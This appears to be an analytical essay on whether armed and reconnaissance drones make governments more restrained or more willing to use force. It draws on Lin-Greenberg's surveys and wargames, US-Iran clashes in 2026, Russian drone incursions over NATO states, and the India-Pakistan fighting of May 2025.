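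This is the clearest case against the simple claim that states show restraint when they lose a drone instead of a crew, but the loss of the drone was not the only reason for the strikes. American forces also destroyed two attack drones that they said threatened shipping. The command dated its strikes to Saturday and Sunday, while The Washington Times (2026) dated the shootdown to Sunday, so some of the strikes may have come before the shootdown.

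On 8 June 2026 an Iranian drone hit an American Apache helicopter near the Strait of Hormuz. A drone boat rescued both crew members unhurt, and investigators had not established whether Iran hit the helicopter on purpose, according to Axios' *Trump vows response after Iran downs U.S. helicopter* (2026). Trump nevertheless wrote that the United States "must, of necessity, respond". The next day American jets struck nearly 20 targets in what one official called a "warning shot", The Aviationist's *US and Iran exchange strikes* (2026) reported. Iran attacked American bases in Jordan, Bahrain and Kuwait in return, in one of the largest exchanges since the ceasefire.

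The MQ-1 and Apache incidents are useful to compare because the same president responded to both within about ten days and in the same area. He publicly promised to avenge the helicopter even though its crew had survived, which is consistent with Lin-Greenberg's survey finding on rescued pilots. But tension had risen between the two incidents. On 5 June the United States shot down Iranian drones and then struck radar sites in Iran, and Israel and Iran exchanged fire shortly before Iran hit the Apache. After a second night of American strikes, DW's *US, Iran exchange strikes for second night* (2026) reported that Trump said he wanted to pressure Tehran in the stalled peace talks. He may have wanted to strike anyway and used the attack on the helicopter as an occasion to do so.

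## Whether cheap drones make the use of force more frequent

The clashes between Iran and the United States show how governments respond after losing an aircraft. Drones may also change how often governments send aircraft and how readily rivals fire on those aircraft. Daniel Haulman, a historian at a US Air Force research agency, summed up the worry about more frequent use as "More willing to lose is more willing to use," as quoted in Providence (2016), an American foreign policy magazine.

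Kaag and Kreps, who called this a moral hazard, were mostly concerned with democracies hunting suspected terrorists. They also feared that drones would widen the choice of targets. In an essay quoted in Foreign Policy In Focus' *As Drones Grown More Precise Their Targets Become Increasingly Vague*, they warn that easy, accurate strikes may make officials careless about whom they kill.

The political scientist Jason Lyall applied the worry to wars between states in a 2020 essay, which Al Majalla reprinted as *Drones Are Destabilizing Global Politics*. An army with cheap armed drones can lose many of them as long as enough reach their targets. In the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, Azerbaijan flew old biplanes by remote control as bait, losing 11 of them. Armenian crews gave away their positions when they switched on their radars to track the biplanes, and Azerbaijan destroyed the radars with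 other drones. Lyall feared that such successes would tempt leaders to restart frozen conflicts, particularly if they thought their advantage would not last. Of the ten countries forecasters expected to acquire armed drones next, nine were in long territorial disputes or internal wars.

That last figure could also reflect countries buying drones because they expect to fight. Lyall chose wars in which drones were used heavily, so his cases cannot show how many disputes stayed quiet even though one side had drones. He himself wrote that drones "do not cause conflict so much as they enable it". His main example, the Turkish TB2, is cheap only compared with a crewed jet. It costs $5 million, about as much as a Predator and more than 100 times as much as a Shahed.

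Lin-Greenberg agrees that drones make the use of force more frequent. In his book, he says they "can lower the threshold for dispatching forces", according to Schleusener's *Bringing Democratic Accountability To Remote Weapons*.

### Sending a drone

Lin-Greenberg asked his 78 officers about a rival state that had threatened its neighbours with chemical weapons and had now begun developing them. The United States planned to destroy the production site with special operations troops, crewed bombers or drones, depending on the version. In every version, the rival had a 50 percent chance of attacking the American force, and the mission had a moderate chance of success.

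Two of the 25 officers who read about troops would have advised launching the mission, compared with 8 of 26 who read about bombers and 17 of 27 who read about drones. The groups are small, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the gap is large. Nine officers in the drone group said they chose as they did because the mission put few or no Americans at risk.

Some officers who rejected the bomber mission had an alternative in mind, and one major suggested a drone or a cruise missile. Cruise missiles have no crew either, so drones add less to a country's freedom to strike if it already has plenty of cruise missiles than if it has none.

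The public's answers were less clear. Among 303 Americans who read the same story, 57 percent would have launched the mission with drones, 52 percent with bombers and 61 percent with troops, differences small enough to be due to chance. Lin-Greenberg then asked 1,609 others whether they approved of the plan, and also varied how likely it was to succeed.

| Force | Approve if success is unlikely | Approve if success is likely |
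|---|---|---|
| Ground troops | 16% | 53% |
| Crewed bombers | 20% | 61% |
| Drones | 40% | 77% |

Replacing bombers with drones raised approval by 16 to 20 points, but a good chance of success raised it by about 40. Drones therefore make the public more willing to support a strike, but not enough to make a mission popular if people expect it to fail.

In *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, McDonald and Walsh (2020) doubt that the absence of risk explains even this much. People who read that leaders have chosen drones may infer something else about the conflict, such as unusual danger to troops, and their answers would partly reflect that guess. When McDonald and Walsh led people in three survey experiments to believe that the weather had determined the choice between drones and ground troops, support for the attack was the same for both.

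This result weakens the claim that drones make the public more willing to support force, but it does not show what governments do. McDonald and Walsh compared drones with ground troops, but in most of the incidents in this debate the choice is between a drone and a crewed aircraft. They also measured public support, whereas Lin-Greenberg found his largest effect among officers. His scenarios fixed the risk of attack, so respondents did not have to guess it, but they did not include leaders' reasons for choosing one force over another.

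Before the shootdown in the Katunia wargame, teams had to photograph a suspected training camp near the border, using a Predator drone, a crewed MC-12 or both. Six of the seven teams sent only the drone. Because every team had to send something, this shows that players prefer drones for a given mission, not that drones lead to more missions. One player, however, suggested using the Predator as "bait to test adversary reactions". Nobody suggested this for the MC-12, which carried four people.

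Lin-Greenberg also points to Iran, which flew drones into Pakistan several times in 2017. Iran had rarely sent crewed aircraft there, although it had hundreds that could carry out reconnaissance. Pakistan shot down one of the drones that June, and the Iranian government did not comment publicly. The drones may have made these flights possible, but Iran also had a new reason to watch the Pakistani side of the border. A month before the shootdown, militants based in Pakistan had attacked Iranian security forces, and Iranian officials had threatened to strike the militants there.

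### Firing on a drone

In another of Lin-Greenberg's scenarios, a rival's armed aircraft approaches a coalition base in the Middle East and does not answer its radio. The rival's aircraft have come near the base five times in the past week, but this one is closer. Half of the officers read that it was a crewed Su-25 attack jet, and the rest read that it was a Shahed 129, a reusable armed drone. Twenty of the 39 officers who read about the drone were willing to shoot it down, compared with 4 of the 39 who read about the jet. Among the public, 36 percent were willing to shoot down the drone and 9 percent the jet.

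Lin-Greenberg's explanation is that people expect a rival to care less about losing a drone than a crewed aircraft. Some officers reasoned this way, including a major who wrote that shooting down the drone would send a message "without loss of enemy life". Iran may have reasoned similarly when it fired on the Global Hawk and spared the P-8.

But there were other reasons to treat the two aircraft differently. Fifty-nine percent of the officers who read about the drone cited its hostile intent or the need to defend the base, compared with 36 percent of those who read about the jet. One officer suggested the jet might have a broken radio. When teams faced the same choice in the wargame, players wondered whether the Su-25's pilot was lost or defecting. A fighter pilot pointed out that warning shots are useless against a drone because nobody is on board to see them.

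These reasons do not depend on how the drone's owner will respond. Harsh retaliation for lost drones might make rivals more cautious, but they would still find it harder to warn a drone away or to imagine an innocent explanation for its approach.

### Weighing more shootdowns against milder responses

CNAS's *Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force* describes a 2016 survey in which respondents imagined a territorial dispute involving their own country or a close ally, and read about either drones or crewed aircraft. Among 259 Americans, 72 percent supported shooting down a rival's drone, compared with 45 percent for a crewed aircraft. But 23 percent would escalate after losing a drone of their own, compared with 64 percent after losing a crewed aircraft.

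Suppose, purely for illustration, that these shares were the probabilities that a government would do the same. Of 100 drone flights, 72 would end in a shootdown, and 23 percent of those, or about 17, would lead to escalation. Of 100 crewed flights, 45 would end in a shootdown and about 29 would lead to escalation. Each drone flight would be less likely to lead to escalation, but drones would cause more escalations in total if governments flew them more than about 1.7 times as often as they would have flown crewed aircraft.

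That threshold is uncertain. AFCEA's *Drone Use Influences Choice to Start or Escalate Conflicts*, an American military communications association's report on the same survey, gives somewhat different shares, which would raise the threshold to about 2.4. The two accounts differ even more on how many people supported sending the aircraft in the first place, so they cannot show whether the threshold would be passed.

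Lin-Greenberg's own surveys suggest the opposite. The table shows the same calculation with his results, counting only an airstrike as escalation and assuming the crewed aircraft's pilot died.

| Respondents | Would shoot down a drone / crewed aircraft | Would escalate after losing a drone / crewed aircraft | Escalations per 100 flights, drone / crewed aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans surveyed by CNAS | 72% / 45% | 23% / 64% | 17 / 29 |
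| Lin-Greenberg's officers | 51% / 10% | 21% / 57% | 11 / 6 |
| Lin-Greenberg's public samples | 36% / 9% | 8% / 27% | 2.9 / 2.5 |

Based on the officers' answers, drones would lead to almost twice as many airstrikes as crewed aircraft, even if governments flew both equally often. Restraint makes each loss less dangerous, but not by enough to offset a fivefold rise in the chance of being shot at. The comparison is rough because it combines an armed intruder near a base with an unarmed reconnaissance aircraft in international airspace, and because some groups contain only about 20 officers. It does show that the result depends heavily on how reluctant a rival is to fire on a crew. If a rival almost never fires on crews, replacing crewed aircraft with drones removes a strong protection.

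Alnajar objects that Lin-Greenberg's book never weighs more frequent use of force against reduced escalation to judge the effect on total violence. Drones might produce more low-level violence without reducing conflict overall. Alnajar adds that Lin-Greenberg concedes drones narrow the range of peaceful bargains, but omits this from his caveats when he suggests, three pages later, that governments reconsider restrictions on drone exports.

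Lin-Greenberg could reply that counting incidents is the wrong measure, since many shootdowns that kill nobody may be better than one war. According to MIT News, he writes that drones "create new rungs on the escalation ladder". Whether these extra options help depends on what governments would otherwise have done. A drone strike lowers the risk of escalation if it replaces a bombing raid by crewed jets, but raises it if it replaces a diplomatic protest. The officers' answers about the chemical weapons site suggest that at least some drone missions would replace inaction.

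Restraint may also vary between countries. CNAS put the same questions to 263 people in India. Like the Americans, they were more willing to send drones than crewed aircraft. But the type of aircraft made no statistically significant difference to whether they would shoot one down or escalate after losing one, though the sample is too small to rule out a modest difference. They were also much more willing than the Americans to escalate over a drone. CNAS suggests that years of clashes with Pakistan over Kashmir may have made Indians more willing to respond to small attacks.

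### Drones that nobody expects back

A government that loses a one-way attack drone has little reason to retaliate, since it never expected the drone back. If the drone gets through and kills people on the ground, the target country must decide whether to retaliate, and the drone's lack of a crew gives that country no reason to hold back.

A low price also makes repeated attacks possible. Ukrainian intelligence estimates that Russia makes about 3,000 jet-powered attack drones a month, according to *Options for a NATO Multinational Drone-Interception Squadron*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI. Lawfare reports that the number of states using drones rose from 16 in 2018 to 40 in 2023. This increase shows how widely drones have spread, but not how many of those governments would have refrained from using force without them.

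Dar (2026), in *Cost Asymmetry And Escalation Dynamics*, argues that repeated cheap attacks can push the defender to escalate, because each one uses up costly interceptors even if it fails. If the defender's stocks run down faster than its factories can replace them, it must either let more drones through or escalate, for example by attacking their launch sites. In Lin-Greenberg's theory, the owner of a lost drone can be patient, but Dar's argument suggests that the defender may lose patience under repeated attacks.

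Dar's framework covers long conventional wars, and he accepts that better defences and help from allies can ease the strain. How it applies to a crisis is less clear, because a government may have to respond long before its stocks run low. Lin-Greenberg's case studies do not resolve this. Alnajar notes that they stop in May 2022, so the book gives Iran's drone and missile attack of April 2024 a single sentence and does not analyse Russia's drone attacks on Ukrainian cities.

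### Russian drones over NATO countries

Since 2025, drones from the war in Ukraine have repeatedly crossed into NATO countries. In September 2025, Dutch F-35s shot down several Russian drones over Poland. The same month, three Russian fighter jets entered Estonian airspace, and NATO intercepted them without trying to shoot them down, according to MIT News. RUSI reports that in the summer of 2026, Romanian jets shot down at least three drones and a Spanish jet shot down another over Romania. That September, Italian jets destroyed a drone of unknown origin over Lithuania.

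This looks much like the pattern in Lin-Greenberg's survey, in which officers were willing to shoot down the drone but not the jet. But the drones over NATO countries may carry warheads, and a drone on a set course cannot be escorted out of the area as a pilot can. NATO commanders therefore had good reasons to fire even if they did not consider Russia's response.

Russia's response is also little evidence of restraint. Russia did not expect to get these drones back, and some of the drones that stray over NATO countries are Ukrainian. A government that does not know who sent a drone has no clear target for retaliation. On 11 November 2026, NATO jets tried twice to destroy a drone over Lithuania and failed. A Lithuanian military official said a Ukrainian attack on Russia that night might have sent it off course, according to Daily Baltic's *NATO jets fail twice to shoot down drone over Lithuania*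 (2026). Later that month, Latvia's military did not identify the origin of another intruding drone, according to Cole's *Two NATO states sound drone alert, scramble fighter jets* (2026).

The uncertainty also makes it hard to tell whether Russia is using force more often. RUSI describes a steady rise in incursions over 18 months. Some may be deliberate tests of NATO's defences. Poland's prime minister called the arrival of two Russian missiles and a suspected drone on 20 November 2026 a likely provocation, according to PBS News' *NATO calls Russian missiles landing in Poland a 'grave violation' of airspace* (2026). But cheap drones can make dangerous incidents more common even if neither Russia nor Ukraine has become more willing to confront NATO, because the more drones they launch at each other, the more will stray across borders.

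NATO does not shoot at every drone. *Kh-101s, a helicopter, and drones* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Polish commanders authorised a shootdown but held fire when the drone turned east. UNITED24 Media's *Russian Drone Enters NATO Airspace* adds that the commanders had considered the safety of civilians below. The jets over Lithuania had also held fire while the drone was over a built-up area. Letting a drone go has risks too. By June, one had hit an apartment building in Galati, Romania, and *Drones Over Europe* (van Benthem and Schmitt, 2026) uses the incident to discuss how international law treats unintended harm.

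The strain Dar describes is already visible in Ukraine, whose F-16s have shot down well over 1,000 attack drones and are now running short of missiles. RUSI proposes that NATO use armed training jets to shoot down drones, saving its best fighters and missiles for deterring Russia. It also warns that some Russian drones carry small anti-aircraft missiles to fire at the aircraft hunting them. If such a drone killed a NATO pilot, the drone's lack of a crew would do little to calm the crisis.

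### India and Pakistan in May 2025

The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 is a harder test, because drones were only one part of it. On 7 May, India struck sites in Pakistan, two weeks after gunmen had killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir. Both countries then sent large numbers of drones across the border. By 10 May they were attacking each other's air bases, and they agreed to a ceasefire that day.

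India's first strikes came before the large drone attacks, so drones did not start this conflict. They did not keep it at a low level either. The order of events fits two readings. Drones may have delayed the attacks on air bases by giving both governments a way to respond without risking pilots, or the drone attacks may have added to the pressure to strike those bases.

The February 2019 crisis between India and Pakistan suggests why pilots still matter. Pakistan shot down an Indian jet and captured its pilot, and India reportedly threatened to fire missiles at Pakistan. Pakistan released him before India fired any. In 2025 the two countries' fighting escalated further even though neither captured a pilot, so avoiding a pilot's capture is not enough to contain a crisis. Dar includes the recent crises between India and Pakistan among his cases, but the four days of fighting in 2025 were a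 short time for the gradual exhaustion he describes to take effect.

### Drones that make their own decisions

Lin-Greenberg told MIT News that the effect of greater autonomy is an open question. His experiments involved remotely piloted drones, yet players in one wargame team already wondered whether an intruding drone was under Katunia's control, lost or malfunctioning. Such doubts would grow if drones chose their own routes or targets. A government could more plausibly blame an attack on a fault, which might give its rival a reason not to retaliate, but the rival might also suspect a lie. According to RUSI, some Russian attack drones already make pre-programmed evasive turns when they detect a spotlight or laser. A drone that could also fire back on its own might turn an interception into an exchange of fire before either government had made a decision.
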